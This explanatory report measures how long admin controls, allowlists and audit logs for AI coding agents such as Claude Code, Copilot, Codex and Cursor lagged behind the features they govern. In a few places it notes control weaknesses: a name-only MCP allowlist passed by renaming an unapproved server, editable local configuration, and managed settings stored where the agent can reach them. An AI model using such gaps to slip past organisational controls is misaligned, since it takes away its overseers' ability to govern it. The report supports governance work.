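# Do safety and governance controls ship after capabilities in AI developer tools?

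## What are AI coding agents, and how can the delay of a control be measured?

An AI coding agent is a system that edits files, runs commands and calls tools to complete a programming task. For example, when a developer describes a bug, the agent reads the relevant code, changes it, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. The agent combines a large language model, which produces text in reply to text, with ordinary software that turns some of that text into actions on a computer.

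An agent on a developer's machine can usually reach most of what the developer can, including source code, passwords in configuration files and the company's internal services. Organisations that use agents therefore want to switch certain features off, keep a record of what the agents did, and stop dangerous actions before they happen. A control is a feature that lets a user or an organisation do any of this. A capability is a released feature that lets the agent do or reach something new, such as search the web or query a database. Vendors often release a capability and a control for the same product on different days. Carefully comparing the release dates can show whether controls tend to come later, and by how much.

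### One request, from proposal to result

Suppose a developer asks for a fix to a failing test. The software sends the request to the model, which proposes running the test suite. The software checks whether that command is allowed. If it is, the software runs it and sends the output back to the model, which proposes the next action. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, repeats this loop until the task is complete or the user cancels it, according to the *Codex Manual*.

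Most controls act at the permission check. Anthropic's documentation for its own agent, Claude Code, includes a sample settings file that lists what the agent may and may not do. The file permits `npm run test`, so the agent can run the tests without asking the developer. It forbids `curl`, a command that fetches data from the internet, and it forbids reading `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords. If the model then proposes to download something with `curl`, the software refuses and sends the model the refusal instead of a result. When no rule covers an action, the software often stops and asks the developer. Codex splits the check into two settings. An approval mode determines when the agent has to ask before it runs a command, and a sandbox mode determines which files it can read or write.

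An admin control is a restriction that an organisation sets and its users cannot override. In Claude Code, admin controls are called managed settings, and the organisation delivers them to its users' tools. Managed settings take precedence over command-line options, which take precedence over three levels of project and personal settings. Permission rules are an exception, because Claude Code merges them across all the levels. A company's prohibitions are therefore added to the developer's own rules, and a company that wants only its own rules to apply has to turn on a separate managed setting.

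Administrators can follow Anthropic's instructions to place a settings file on every machine, or they can send the settings from a web console. A file on the company's laptops does not reach sessions that Anthropic hosts in its own cloud. Administrators can also centrally manage settings in VS Code, the Microsoft code editor in which many agents run. Microsoft's *Centrally manage VS Code settings with policies* explains that a company policy overrides the user's setting at every level.

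A blocking hook lets a program written by the organisation or the user check a proposed action just before it runs, and refuse it. A bank might write a program that rejects any command aimed at its live customer database.

An audit log records for administrators who, or which agent, did what and when, but it doesn't block any action. A complete log covers the whole loop, including what the model proposed, whether a rule or a person allowed it, and what result came back. Many tools also send telemetry, a stream of event data, to a collector the customer chooses, often in a common format called OpenTelemetry. Telemetry can serve as an audit log, although vendors did not always build it for that purpose. Access to audit logs sometimes depends on the customer's plan. The *Codex Manual* lists them under OpenAI's Enterprise and Edu plans but not under the cheaper Business plan.

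When any of these controls breaks, it can fail open, meaning the action goes ahead, or fail closed, meaning the software refuses the action. By default, Claude Code starts without waiting for settings from the company's console. An administrator can change this with a managed setting, listed by Anthropic, that makes the program exit if it cannot fetch fresh settings.

### The products, plugins and MCP

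Claude Code began as a terminal program. Anthropic released it as a research preview on 24 February 2025 and made it generally available on 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025). A preview is a feature offered for trial, and general availability means the vendor fully supports it. Codex runs in the terminal, in code editors, on the web and on phones. GitHub Copilot started as an autocompletion tool and now includes agents that work in the editor or on GitHub's servers. Cursor is a code editor built around an agent. Google has released several coding agents, including Gemini CLI for the terminal and Jules, which works in the cloud. Each place where the same agent runs is called a surface, and a control that exists on one surface may be missing on another.

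Vendors also let outsiders extend their agents. A plugin is an installable bundle that can add commands, hooks, instructions or connections to an agent, and a marketplace is a catalogue from which people install plugins. The connections mostly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools to the agent, and it can run on the developer's machine or as a hosted service. Anthropic's *Connect to MCP servers* gives searching an issue tracker, querying a database and controlling a web browser as examples of what an agent can do with these tools. Adding one server can considerably expand what an agent can access and do, so an administrator might want a say in which servers developers connect.

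### Control lag, and one worked example

Control lag is the date a control was first released minus the date the capability it governs was first released. It is positive if the control came later, zero if the two shipped together, and negative if the control came first. Often one date or the other is known only as a range. If the capability appeared between days *a* and *b*, and the control between days *c* and *d*, the lag lies between *c* − *b* and *d* − *a*.

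MCP in Claude Code is a convenient example because the control closely matches the capability. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), which lists releases by version number, first mentions MCP in entries dated 2 April 2025. The entry for version 2.0.22, dated 17 October 2025, adds an MCP allowlist and denylist for enterprises. Administrators can use an allowlist to permit only the servers it names, or a denylist to block specific servers. The two dates are 198 days apart.

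That lag is a minimum. Seventeen versions, from 0.2.21 to 0.2.61, are all dated 2 April in the public list, and Anthropic did not release seventeen versions in a day. Somebody probably started the list around then and gave the whole backlog one date. Developers install Claude Code from npm, a public registry of software packages, and the security company Snyk lists the day each version appeared there. Snyk's *@anthropic-ai/claude-code vulnerabilities* gives 28 February for version 0.2.29 and 19 March for version 0.2.50. The first MCP entry belongs to version 0.2.31, which must fall between the two, so the lag grows to between 212 and 231 days.

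Claude Code supported MCP before version 0.2.31. That version's entry adds a debugging mode for errors from MCP servers, which would be useless unless Claude Code could already connect to one. No earlier entry announces the connection, but it can't have been available to the public before 24 February, when Claude Code was first released. Counting from that date, the lag would be 235 days, so the true figure is between 212 and 235. Three weeks of uncertainty matters little for a delay of about seven months, but it would be too much to measure a delay of ten days.

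The choice of which dates to compare makes a much bigger difference than the errors in them.

| Capability and its date | Control and its date | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's research preview, 24 February 2025 | MCP allowlist, 17 October 2025 | 235 |
| First MCP entry, as npm dates it, 28 February to 19 March | MCP allowlist, 17 October | 212 to 231 |
| First MCP entry, as the changelog dates it, 2 April | MCP allowlist, 17 October | 198 |
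| Claude Code's general availability, 22 May | MCP allowlist, 17 October | 148 |
| Sign-in for remote MCP servers, 18 June | MCP allowlist, 17 October | 121 |
| First MCP entry, as npm dates it, 28 February to 19 March | A user's command for tool permissions, 27 or 28 February | −20 to 0 |

It is better to measure the delay from a product's first release, because exposure starts then. Developers could install Claude Code in February even if their company chose to wait, and the company had no means of stopping them from connecting it to an outside server. There is a case for counting from general availability, which shortens the delay by about two months or more, because a vendor that labels a product a preview has told customers that it is unfinished, and a cautious company can wait. General availability is the better start for the narrower question of whether a vendor had its controls ready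 when it told businesses that the product was ready.

An analyst should compare a capability and its control at the same release stage. Comparing a capability's preview with a control's general availability adds the control's trial period to the measured delay. Matching stages across vendors is difficult because their labels differ. OpenAI's manual sorts some Codex features into "Under development", "Experimental", "Beta" and "Stable", and none of these matches exactly what Anthropic means by a research preview.

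In the last row of the table, the control shipped no later than the capability. Version 0.2.26 of Claude Code gave users a command for managing tool permissions, and the npm dates place it on 27 or 28 February, no later than the first MCP entry. Developers therefore had some way to restrict the agent from about the start. The entry for the command refers to tools in general, so it is unclear how well the command covered MCP tools in those first weeks. As late as 9 May, Anthropic was fixing a bug in which the permission prompt for MCP did not always show correctly. Still, for the same capability in the same product, the lag is near zero for users and about seven months for administrators. Both figures are correct, but the administrator lag matters more to an organisation, because a permission that each developer can grant does not restrict developers.

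Measuring the delay also requires choosing how strict an admin control must be. Anthropic's current settings list has one key for the MCP allowlist and another, for managed settings only, that makes the software respect only the administrator's allowlist. The second key would have little purpose unless users' own allowlists otherwise applied. If they applied in October 2025, users could widen that month's list, and a control they could not override arrived only with the second key. The settings list does not date that key, but the lag would then be longer than any in the table.

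However, the figure of 212 to 235 days may overstate how long organisations had no control over MCP. It measures the lag until administrators could choose servers by name, but managed settings can also carry permission rules. If administrators could already use these rules to block MCP tools in the summer of 2025, they had a cruder control over MCP before the allowlist.

### Where the dates mislead

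The managed-settings file shows how hard it can be to date a control. The changelog has no entry announcing the file from April to early November 2025. A later copy of the changelog (Anthropic, 2026) has an entry for 3 December 2025 about the folder where Windows machines keep managed settings, so the file was in use by then. The entry for 12 December lists new support for "enterprise managed settings", which customers had to request from their account team. This probably refers to a new way of delivering the settings, from Anthropic's servers. A researcher who searched for that phrase and took 12 December as the date of the control would place it 56 days after the MCP allowlist, which administrators set in the same file. The file itself can only be dated to a range of many months.

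Documentation can sometimes narrow the range of dates on which a control could have shipped, though a settings page often provides only an earliest or a latest possible date. For example, Anthropic notes that a switch for disabling Remote Control, a feature for steering a session from a phone or browser, requires version 2.1.128 or later. The changelog dates version 2.1.114 to 18 April 2026, so the switch came no earlier than that.

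Other releases are missing from the changelog. Snyk lists twenty versions of Claude Code between 29 August and 19 September 2025, and ten of them have no changelog entry. Nine of those may have contained only trivial changes, but version 1.0.105, which reached npm on 4 September, fixed a security hole reported by the AI red team at the chipmaker NVIDIA, a group that attacks systems to find weaknesses. GitLab's advisory database records the fix. When a capability's release is missing from the changelog, the capability looks newer than it is and the measured lag is too short. If the missing release is a control's, the lag is too long or the control seems not to exist.

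Two pages from the same company can give different dates for the same feature. According to the June 2025 release notes, Anthropic added two ways of reaching MCP servers over the web, SSE and HTTP, on 18 June. In the changelog, SSE arrives with version 0.2.54, which npm dates to 25 March, and the 18 June entry adds only HTTP and a sign-in procedure for remote servers. The release notes combine three months of work into one announcement, so someone who relied on them would date SSE 85 days late and make its control lag 85 days too short. The changelog also groups releases, with five versions dated 17 April 2025, though npm dates two of them to 9 April. The lists agree by the autumn, and Snyk's dates for early October match the changelog to within a day. The end date in the MCP example is therefore reliable, although version 2.0.21 is dated one day later than version 2.0.22. The early dates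 are less reliable, and for Claude Code they belong mostly to capabilities.

Controls that have never shipped pose a different problem because they have no end date from which to calculate a lag. Leaving them out makes the average delay look too short. For example, a vendor might release four capabilities, add controls for three of them after 30, 60 and 90 days, and still have none for the fourth after 400 days. The three completed lags average 60 days. Including the fourth at 400 days raises the average to 145, and that figure will keep rising until the control ships. Medical statisticians call such observations censored, as when a patient is still alive at the end of a trial. The remedy is to keep unfinished cases in the data, recording this one as "at least 400 days", and to prefer the median, which here is 75 days however long the fourth control takes.

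Censoring can also make delays appear to shrink. By early December 2026, the completed lag for a capability released that September can be at most about three months, while the lag for one released in March 2025 can be as long as twenty. An analyst who compares only completed lags from the two years will see a shorter delay in 2026 even if vendors ship controls no faster than before.

Anyone who looks for delays by reading user complaints will find long ones and miss the controls that shipped with no delay. Users open an issue on a public tracker when a control is missing. When Anthropic released hooks for Claude Code on 30 June 2025, for example, it thanked users for their input in GitHub issues, so there is a record of people asking for that control. A control that was there on the first day has no such record, and often no changelog entry of its own. When the plugin system arrived on 9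 October 2025, the commands for installing and disabling plugins shared a single line of the changelog. This bias probably distorts the results more than any wrong date does, because better records cannot correct it.

### What "reliably" would require

To establish that controls reliably ship after capabilities, researchers would have to find that the control came later in most pairs, at several vendors and for different types of control. Delays at one company with a slow enterprise team would not be enough, nor would late audit logs if blocking hooks arrived on time. Researchers would also have to choose the pairs before looking at the dates. They could list every capability in each vendor's launch announcements over a fixed period and record which control would count for each one, on which surface, for which customers and at which stage of release. They would then search for the dates and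 keep pairs with no control in the count.

Whether a lag is positive or negative is weak evidence without its size. A vendor can hardly release a switch for a feature well before the feature exists, so a dedicated control can be very late but only slightly early. Negative lags come mainly from general controls, such as a permission system that already covers whatever tools the vendor adds next. Even a diligent vendor will have some small positive lags, and an error of a day or two in the records can make a simultaneous release look late, but a lag of several months needs another explanation.

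The pairs are not all separate pieces of evidence, because one release often closes several gaps at once. In October 2025, for example, an Anthropic release added an allowlist and a denylist in a single entry, and treating those as two delays would count one decision twice. If twenty lags were independent coin tosses, fifteen or more would be positive about 2 per cent of the time, but that calculation does not hold when several lags come from the same decision.

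The sample of features from Claude Code, Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Google's agents is illustrative and does not meet this standard, because nobody fixed the list in advance and it leans towards features whose dates are public and whose absence people noticed. It can show that long delays happen, at which vendors and for which controls, and it can provide counterexamples, but it cannot show the share of all capabilities whose controls came late. Dates for Codex come from OpenAI's documentation, announcements and issue tracker. Documentation is good evidence that a feature exists but seldom shows when it arrived, so a lag for Codex will more often be a range than an exact number of days.

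## Could administrators restrict new agent features when they launched?

GitHub Copilot's agent mode, which first appeared in VS Code, lets Copilot edit files, run terminal commands and correct its own errors inside a code editor. Microsoft makes VS Code and owns GitHub, and each company offers a switch for turning agent mode off. The two switches arrived seven months apart, so the lag between the feature and its controls depends heavily on which switch is used to measure it.

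### Copilot's agent mode in editors

Microsoft introduced agent mode in February 2025 in VS Code Insiders, a test version of the editor, and by early March had begun gradually rolling it out to the stable version that most developers use. On 6 March, GitHub (2025) told customers on its Business and Enterprise plans that an administrator had to opt in to "Editor Preview Features" before their developers could use agent mode. This control was crude because it also unlocked other unfinished features, including some alternative models for code completion.

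GitHub (2025) announced on 3 April 2025 that the general rollout of agent mode was starting that day with VS Code 1.99. Four days later, Nikolic (2025) wrote in *Agent mode*, on behalf of the VS Code team, that everyone would have the feature by default within weeks.

GitHub added a dedicated policy for agent mode on 3 November 2025, which let enterprises and organisations turn it off in their developers' editors. Before that, according to GitHub, agent mode had been on for all users. GitHub set the new policy to "Enabled" to avoid disrupting anyone, so agent mode stayed on at a company until an administrator turned it off. Counting from 3 April, the lag is 214 days.

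"On for all users" seems to conflict with the opt-in that GitHub described in March. Most likely, the opt-in stopped applying to agent mode once it left preview. It may have lasted into April, because Microsoft's release notes for that version, *March 2025 (version 1.99)* (2025), included a note for users who could not find agent mode that their organisation's policy might have disabled it. If so, companies had a switch in the spring, lost it at some point, and received another in November. The 214 days would then be the maximum length of the gap.

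A company that managed its developers' computers could also restrict agent mode through VS Code policies, which an IT department installs on each machine through Group Policy on Windows or a configuration profile on a Mac. In June 2025, Microsoft's *Enterprise support* listed a policy called `ChatAgentMode`, which controls whether agent mode is on, and gave 1.99 as the first version to support it. The general rollout of agent mode began with that same version, so the lag for this control was zero. Version 1.99 was also the first to support device management on macOS.

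Companies with developers on Linux had to wait. Microsoft said on its page at the time that Linux support was "not on the roadmap", but added it in version 1.106. That version probably came out in November, since version 1.102 came out on 9 July 2025 and Microsoft was publishing about one numbered version a month. This puts the Linux lag at about seven months.

The device policy is an admin control, so some companies could restrict agent mode before November, but only on computers they managed. The policy doesn't cover a contractor who signs in to the company's Copilot account on a personal laptop, whereas GitHub's policy does because it applies to the account. The person who runs Copilot at a company may also not be the one who edits Group Policy, and might not know that the device policy exists.

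Documentation can make the right control harder to find. GitHub's page on agent management states that agents running in VS Code "are not managed through GitHub at all", although administrators can manage them through GitHub's November policy. An administrator who relied on the page would have no reason to look for the policy.

On 19 May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced previews of agent mode for Visual Studio (a separate product from VS Code), JetBrains, Eclipse and Xcode. The VS Code device policy has no effect in any of them. GitHub's policy came 168 days after the announcement, though the preview opt-in may have covered part of that time. Microsoft says Visual Studio has its own Group Policy setting for disabling agent mode, but it is unclear when that setting was added.

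A control that ships on time can also become incomplete when the vendor adds new features. By late 2026, Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* warned that `ChatAgentMode` did not block all agent use. The setting removes the Agent option from one menu, but developers can still start agent sessions through components that Microsoft added to the editor later.

### Copilot's MCP allowlist

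VS Code 1.99 also brought MCP servers to the stable editor, along with a device policy for turning them off. Companies that relied on GitHub's account settings seem to have been able to turn them off too, because the preview opt-in covered MCP at first. MCP support became generally available on 9 July 2025, and Microsoft's *June 2025 (version 1.102)* (2025) describes a Copilot policy that let organisations control it. This policy replaced the preview opt-in, according to GitHub's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) support in VS Code is generally available* (2025). GitHub therefore had a permanent control for MCP ready when the preview ended, which it apparently did not have for agent mode.

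An on/off switch is of limited use for MCP, because a company may want its developers to query the issue tracker but not to connect to an unknown third party's server. GitHub addressed this with a registry, a list of approved servers that the company hosts itself. The administrator enters the registry's address on GitHub's policy page and chooses either "Allow all" or "Registry only". "Allow all" is the default and treats the registry only as a list of recommendations. With "Registry only", the editor blocks every server that is not in the registry.

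Enforcement arrived one editor at a time. It began on 12 September 2025 with GitHub's *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* (2025). Developers on the stable version could see the catalogue but could still run any server, regardless of policy. GitHub planned to fix this in October. Three other editors got enforcement on 28 October, with GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for Copilot in JetBrains, Eclipse, and Xcode* (2025), 162 days after they got agent mode and MCP. Stable VS Code followed on 18 November, 229 days after it got MCP, according to GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025). Visual Studio users could still run any server. In stable VS Code, both the April feature and the November control were previews, so the comparison is fair. The 229-day delay is close to the 212 to 235 days that Claude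 Code's users waited for an MCP allowlist.

In the November version, developers could still override the restriction for servers on their own machines. It checked only the server's name, so an unapproved program would pass if someone gave it the name of an approved one, and GitHub acknowledged that developers could edit the local configuration. In September GitHub had promised stricter checks on a server's command, arguments and environment variables by October, but the November release did not have them. GitHub advised companies with strict requirements to put only remote servers in their catalogue, because the editor also checked those by web address.

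GitHub had introduced the stricter check by 6 August 2026, according to its *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026). Administrators can now approve a local server by its exact command and arguments. They can still match servers by name, but GitHub describes this as a convenience, not a security control. The new allowlist came 490 days after MCP reached stable VS Code, or 393 days measured from general availability to general availability. Both figures are upper limits because GitHub may have tightened the registry check earlier. Copilot's terminal program had received the registry version in April 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot CLI supports custom registry based MCP allowlists* (2026).

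### How managed settings work

The August allowlist is part of Copilot's managed settings, a system GitHub began building in May 2026. Claude Code and Codex have similar systems.

All three can take their rules from the vendor's server, a file on each machine, or the company's device-management software, which writes them to a protected part of the operating system. For Copilot's server route, the administrator saves a file called `managed-settings.json` in a private GitHub repository, and it takes effect within about an hour, according to GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings*. Colleagues can review changes to the rules as they would changes to code. The server route reaches any computer where an employee signs in with the company's account.

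Administrators may set different rules through two routes, and vendors resolve the conflict differently. Copilot ranks device management first, the server second and the file third. Codex ranks its cloud rules above device management. Suppose a security team uses the top-ranked route to restrict which tools an agent can use, while the IT department bans unattended commands through a lower-ranked one. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, Codex merges the layers field by field, so both rules apply. GitHub's first description of Copilot's system, published in July (GitHub, 2026), said that the highest-ranked route "wins outright". Read literally, that means Copilot would have ignored the IT department's ban. Microsoft's current documentation instead says that Copilot compares most settings one at a time and combines permission rules to give the most restrictive result.

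Codex has a similar problem with user groups. An administrator can write different rules for different groups, but a developer who belongs to two of them gets only the rules of the first group that matches. If that group's rules limit file access and the second group's rules require approval for commands, the approval requirement doesn't apply to that developer.

When a developer's setting conflicts with the company's, the company's applies, but tools handle the conflict differently. Copilot's terminal program has a `--yolo` option, which lets the agent run commands, read files and fetch web pages without asking. If the company has disabled this, the program blocks the option. Codex instead falls back to a permitted value and notifies the user. For example, if a developer requests full disk access but the company's `requirements.toml` file allows the agent to write only in the project folder,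 Codex starts with the narrower access. If the company and the developer both have rules about the same command, Codex follows the stricter one.

Some of the settings that administrators deliver are defaults rather than restrictions. Codex also has "managed defaults", which a developer can change during a session but Codex restores at the next start. Copilot's managed choice of model is a default of the same sort. Someone looking for the first managed setting might find one of these defaults and date the control too early.

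Copilot's managed-settings system distributed features before it could restrict them. GitHub (2026) launched it in May 2026 so that companies could supply plugins to their developers. On 17 June, GitHub added the first restriction, on running without approval, which its *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) calls "our first governance capability" in the system. The system became generally available on 1 July, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026), and by the end of July GitHub (2026) had extended it to its desktop app and cloud agent.

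VS Code 1.99 introduced an experimental setting that automatically approves every tool the agent tries to use. Microsoft warned that users who turned it on would lose the chance to cancel destructive actions. The same version included a device policy to control the setting, but GitHub's managed setting for the same behaviour came 440 days later. When Microsoft turned on Autopilot, a more autonomous mode, by default in VS Code 1.124, organisations could manage it through VS Code's existing auto-approval setting, according to Techzine.

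### Claude Code and Codex

The managed-settings file for Claude Code has no firm release date, but it seems to have made at least one later restriction quick to add. On 20 October 2025, Anthropic released a sandbox for Claude Code that limits what shell commands can access. An escape hatch lets commands run outside the sandbox, and on 30 October Anthropic added a setting to disable it "at policy level". The lag was ten days if the escape hatch existed at launch, and less if Anthropic added it later.

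Server delivery of settings probably launched on 12 December 2025, 204 days after Claude Code became generally available, and at first only on request. It gave companies without device management a practical way to send rules to every developer. Anthropic was still strengthening it more than ten months later. On 30 October 2026, it made Claude's file tools ask before editing the stored copy of the settings, because that copy sits on the developer's machine, where the agent can reach it. A release the next day removed the prompt that could ask Team and Enterprise users to approve settings from the server, and made Claude Code refuse a stored copy that fails verification.

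Remote Control launched in February 2026, and its off switch followed between 18 April and 5 June, a lag of 49 to 124 days. The latest date comes from Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026), which covers releases from 2.1.158 onwards, while the switch requires only 2.1.128. The lag may overstate how long companies had no control, since Anthropic recommends the switch for enforcement on individual devices, which suggests that an organisation-wide setting exists elsewhere. Some limits on Remote Control took longer. Until 9 November 2026, a connected phone or browser could move a session out of the folder where the developer had started it.

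Anthropic's June release also let companies control which versions of Claude Code their developers run. An administrator can set a minimum and a maximum version, and a copy outside that range shows a message to update and exits at startup. The update and repair commands still work. This control arrived more than fifteen months after Claude Code did. By then, companies already had cruder options, such as turning off automatic updates.

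The maximum matters most for new features. By default, Claude Code installs each release as it appears, so a feature can reach developers before an administrator has read about it. A maximum lets the company test a release first and wait if a control is missing, but it also delays security fixes, some of which are urgent. Copies from before June 2026 presumably don't support the minimum setting, so it can't stop developers from running them. In VS Code, a company can require a minimum version for the editor's AI features to work, but it can't set a maximum.

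OpenAI's `requirements.toml` can restrict more than any single setting described so far. It covers approvals, file access, web search, hooks, MCP servers and individual features such as the agent's use of a browser. Its release date is too unclear to calculate a lag, but it must have come after `managed_config.toml`, because Codex still treats two fields in that file as fixed requirements "for backwards compatibility". `managed_config.toml` now holds defaults that users can change.

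### Features that nobody has configured

A vendor can decide in advance what happens when a new feature arrives and the administrator has done nothing.

On 26 August 2026, GitHub began applying a single company-wide policy to any AI model that a Copilot Business or Enterprise customer had not configured, according to its *Global model policy generally available* (2026). GitHub had given four weeks' notice on 30 July in *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026). The policy is "enabled" by default, and GitHub warned that unconfigured models would then "become available to your users", so they had apparently been unavailable before. GitHub kept any settings that customers had explicitly chosen. Administrators who switch the policy to "disabled" have a control in place before each later model arrives, which is a negative lag. Otherwise, their users get new models automatically,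 except those with openly downloadable weights and those outside GitHub's data-retention agreement.

Codex also allows any feature that an administrator's requirements don't mention, so the administrator has to learn each new feature's name to turn it off. Anthropic, by contrast, blocks channels on its Team and Enterprise plans until an administrator enables them. Channels are a Claude Code feature that lets certain plugins push messages into a session. Customers who pay through an API key get channels by default, unless their company has deployed managed settings.

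Controls that ship after a feature tend to start out permissive, because people are already using the feature. GitHub's agent-mode policy began as "Enabled" for this reason. If the policy had shipped with the feature, GitHub could have set it to "off" without interrupting anyone's work. One day after releasing the policy, GitHub (2025) fixed a fault in how Copilot policies pass from an enterprise to its organisations. After the fix, policies that an enterprise left unconfigured would default to "Disabled" for its organisations. But GitHub did not change organisations that had already enabled something through the fault, again to avoid disruption. A delay can therefore continue to have effects after the control ships.

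### The dates side by side

| Capability and its date | Control and its date | Lag in days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent mode, general rollout in VS Code, 3 April 2025 | Device policy for Windows and macOS, same release | 0 | Microsoft |
| Agent mode, as above | Device policy for Linux, about November 2025 (estimated) | About 210 | Microsoft |
| Agent mode, as above | Copilot account policy, 3 November 2025 | Up to 214 | GitHub |
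| MCP in stable VS Code, 3 April 2025 | Device policy to turn it off, same release | 0 | Microsoft |
| MCP, as above | Registry allowlist, 18 November 2025 | 229 | GitHub |
| MCP, as above | Allowlist that checks a local server's command, by 6 August 2026 | Up to 490 | GitHub |
| Automatic approval of all tools in VS Code, 3 April 2025 | Device policy, same release | 0 | Microsoft |
| Automatic approval, as above | Copilot managed setting, 17 June 2026 | 440 | GitHub |
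| Claude Code's sandbox escape hatch, 20 to 30 October 2025 (uncertain) | Setting to close it, 30 October 2025 | 0 to 10 | Anthropic |
| Claude Code's Remote Control, February 2026 (day uncertain) | Switch to disable it, 18 April to 5 June 2026 (uncertain) | 49 to 124 | Anthropic |
| Claude Code's research preview, 24 February 2025 | Required version range, 1 to 5 June 2026 | 462 to 466 | Anthropic |

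The three firm cases of zero lag all come from one VS Code release, so they count as a single piece of evidence. VS Code had supported Group Policy since version 1.69, well before agent mode, and Microsoft said it aimed to turn existing settings into policies. Once agent mode had an ordinary setting, a company-wide version needed little new infrastructure. The same explanation fits the control that closed Claude Code's escape hatch, since Anthropic could add a key to an existing settings system.

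The longest lags for a specific feature were for controls that required a new way to enforce rules through the user's account or to tell one MCP server from another. VS Code has a good record for companies that want to turn a feature off completely on laptops they manage, but companies that want to allow the feature within limits have had to wait at least seven months at both GitHub and Anthropic. The comparison has no measured lag for Codex, and the table has no entries for Cursor or Google's agents, so the pattern may not hold for those products.

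## When did audit logs start to record what agents did?

Administrators who leave an agent switched on will sometimes need to find out what it did. Suppose a developer asks an agent on her laptop to tidy a project folder, and a week later a colleague notices that `refunds.csv`, which has no backup, is missing. Vendors offer four kinds of record that might explain the loss, and have used the word "audit" for all of them.

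| Kind of record | What it might tell an investigator |
|---|---|
| Changes to settings | The day before, an administrator removed the rule that made the agent ask before deleting files |
| Sign-ins and usage | The developer signed in at 9:02 and used the agent heavily that afternoon |
| Agent sessions | She started a session at 14:10, and it finished normally at 14:31 |
| Individual actions with their content | At 14:18 the agent ran `rm refunds.csv`, after she had told it to remove anything unused |

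Only the record of individual actions shows that the agent deleted the file and what the developer had asked for. But if the agent runs a clean-up script that happens to delete `refunds.csv`, the record may contain only the script's name and output, not the deletion.

### GitHub's agent events

On 19 May 2025, GitHub released a preview of its cloud coding agent, which works on tasks in the background (GitHub, 2025). By June, a developer could open the agent's session log from the pull request, the page where a colleague reviews a proposed change. The log included Copilot's "internal monologue" and the tools it used, according to GitHub's *Using the Copilot coding agent logs*. A detailed record of actions existed within about six weeks of launch, but an administrator had to know which pull request to open to see it.

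Administrators got a company-wide record on 28 October 2025, after a lag of 162 days, with the preview described in GitHub's *Enterprise AI controls & the agent control plane are in public preview*. GitHub added an `agent_session.task` event to the audit log to show whether a session has started, finished or failed. It also added a field that marks an action as an agent's, and two fields that identify the person the agent was acting for.

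The agent events became generally available on 26 February 2026, according to GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available*. The cloud agent had left preview in September 2025, a release listed in GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of gh-copilot CLI extension*. The lag between those two releases is 149 to 178 days, depending on the day in September, so the choice of release stage makes little difference here.

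These events would not help anyone find `refunds.csv`, because they covered only agents on GitHub's servers. In February 2026, GitHub was still promising to extend session coverage to VS Code and Copilot's terminal program. Deletions by the cloud agent are easier to trace because it saves its work as commits, which preserve earlier versions of the files. Since March 2026, each commit has also linked to the full session log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026).

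Administrators could first get prompts, responses and tool calls from developers' own machines on 2 July 2026, when GitHub released a preview of session streaming (GitHub, *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview*, 2026). The preview came 409 days after the cloud agent's launch and 455 days after the general rollout of agent mode in VS Code. A company can stream the data to its own security system or download the last 48 hours on request. At first, GitHub offered the preview only to enterprises that create and manage their developers' GitHub accounts.

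Each streamed record contains the text of one request or response, cut to fit a 1 MB limit, along with the user's ID and the time. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists no separate session field for these records, although the ordinary audit events have one. An investigator may therefore have to search by user and time, then look for the `rm` command in the text.

An "audit" feature may cover only settings. GitHub's *Audit repository Copilot cloud agent configuration via the REST API*, released as a preview in May 2026, lets a company check which MCP servers, tools and firewall rules the cloud agent has in each repository. This would help find a badly configured repository, but it gives no history of what the agent did there.

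### OpenAI's and Cursor's logs

OpenAI announced its cloud version of Codex in the week before 19 May 2025, according to Neowin's *Microsoft takes on OpenAI Codex with the new GitHub Copilot coding agent* (2025). It announced Codex usage logs 207 to 213 days later, on 11 December 2025, in an update to its post *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024). The post describes an interface for retrieving employees' ChatGPT conversations and uploaded files, which had been running since July 2024. OpenAI therefore already had a compliance system when it launched Codex, but did not add the coding agent to it until December.

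The same update added logs of sign-ins and administrators' actions. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Enterprise in 2023, so these ordinary records came about two years or more after the product. The novelty of agents therefore can't fully explain why the Codex logs were late.

OpenAI did not describe the fields in a Codex usage record, but the name suggests that it covers how much people used Codex, not which files Codex changed. Codex's telemetry is more detailed. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) lists an event for each decision about a tool, with the tool's name, the outcome, and whether a setting or a person decided. Another event records the tool's result. Codex sends the length of each prompt but redacts the text unless the customer opts in.

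Cursor's audit log has about a hundred event types, but none records the commands that its coding agent runs. Cursor's *Compliance and Monitoring* lists administrative events such as sign-ins, role changes, new API keys and changes to the MCP allowlist. Cursor states that the log leaves out prompts, agent output and generated code. The log could still help an investigator. For example, if an administrator had deleted a hook that protected data files, the log would show who deleted it and include the text of the hook's script.

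Cursor tells customers who want a record of development activity to create one with hooks, which can also block actions. When a user submits a prompt, one of its sample scripts sends the user's ID and the time to the company's server, but not the prompt's text. Cursor advises logging this sort of metadata instead of content where possible, because prompts and code may contain sensitive information. It also offers a separate telemetry export, in which prompts, responses and tool data are optional. Through that export, Cursor can deliver a record of the shell commands and web browsing of Grok Bot, another of its agents, so it can clearly record an agent's actions. Its audit log still has no such record for the coding agent, so that lag has not ended.

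### Claude Code and Cowork

Claude Code could send telemetry within 98 days of its first preview, and possibly from the start. Anthropic's changelog first mentions telemetry on 2 June 2025, when Anthropic lengthened the default interval between transmissions from one second to five, so telemetry already existed by then. On 3 July 2025, Anthropic added the parameters of shell commands to the event that records permission decisions. From then on, the telemetry would probably have included the command `rm refunds.csv`.

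Later entries mostly describe changes that made the data easier to trust and sort. In July 2025, Anthropic fixed a bug that reported the wrong organisation after a change of sign-in, which could have misled an investigator. In September it let the program and the collector verify each other's identity. The entry for 3 November 2026 lists new fields for the customer's plan, type of seat and model provider.

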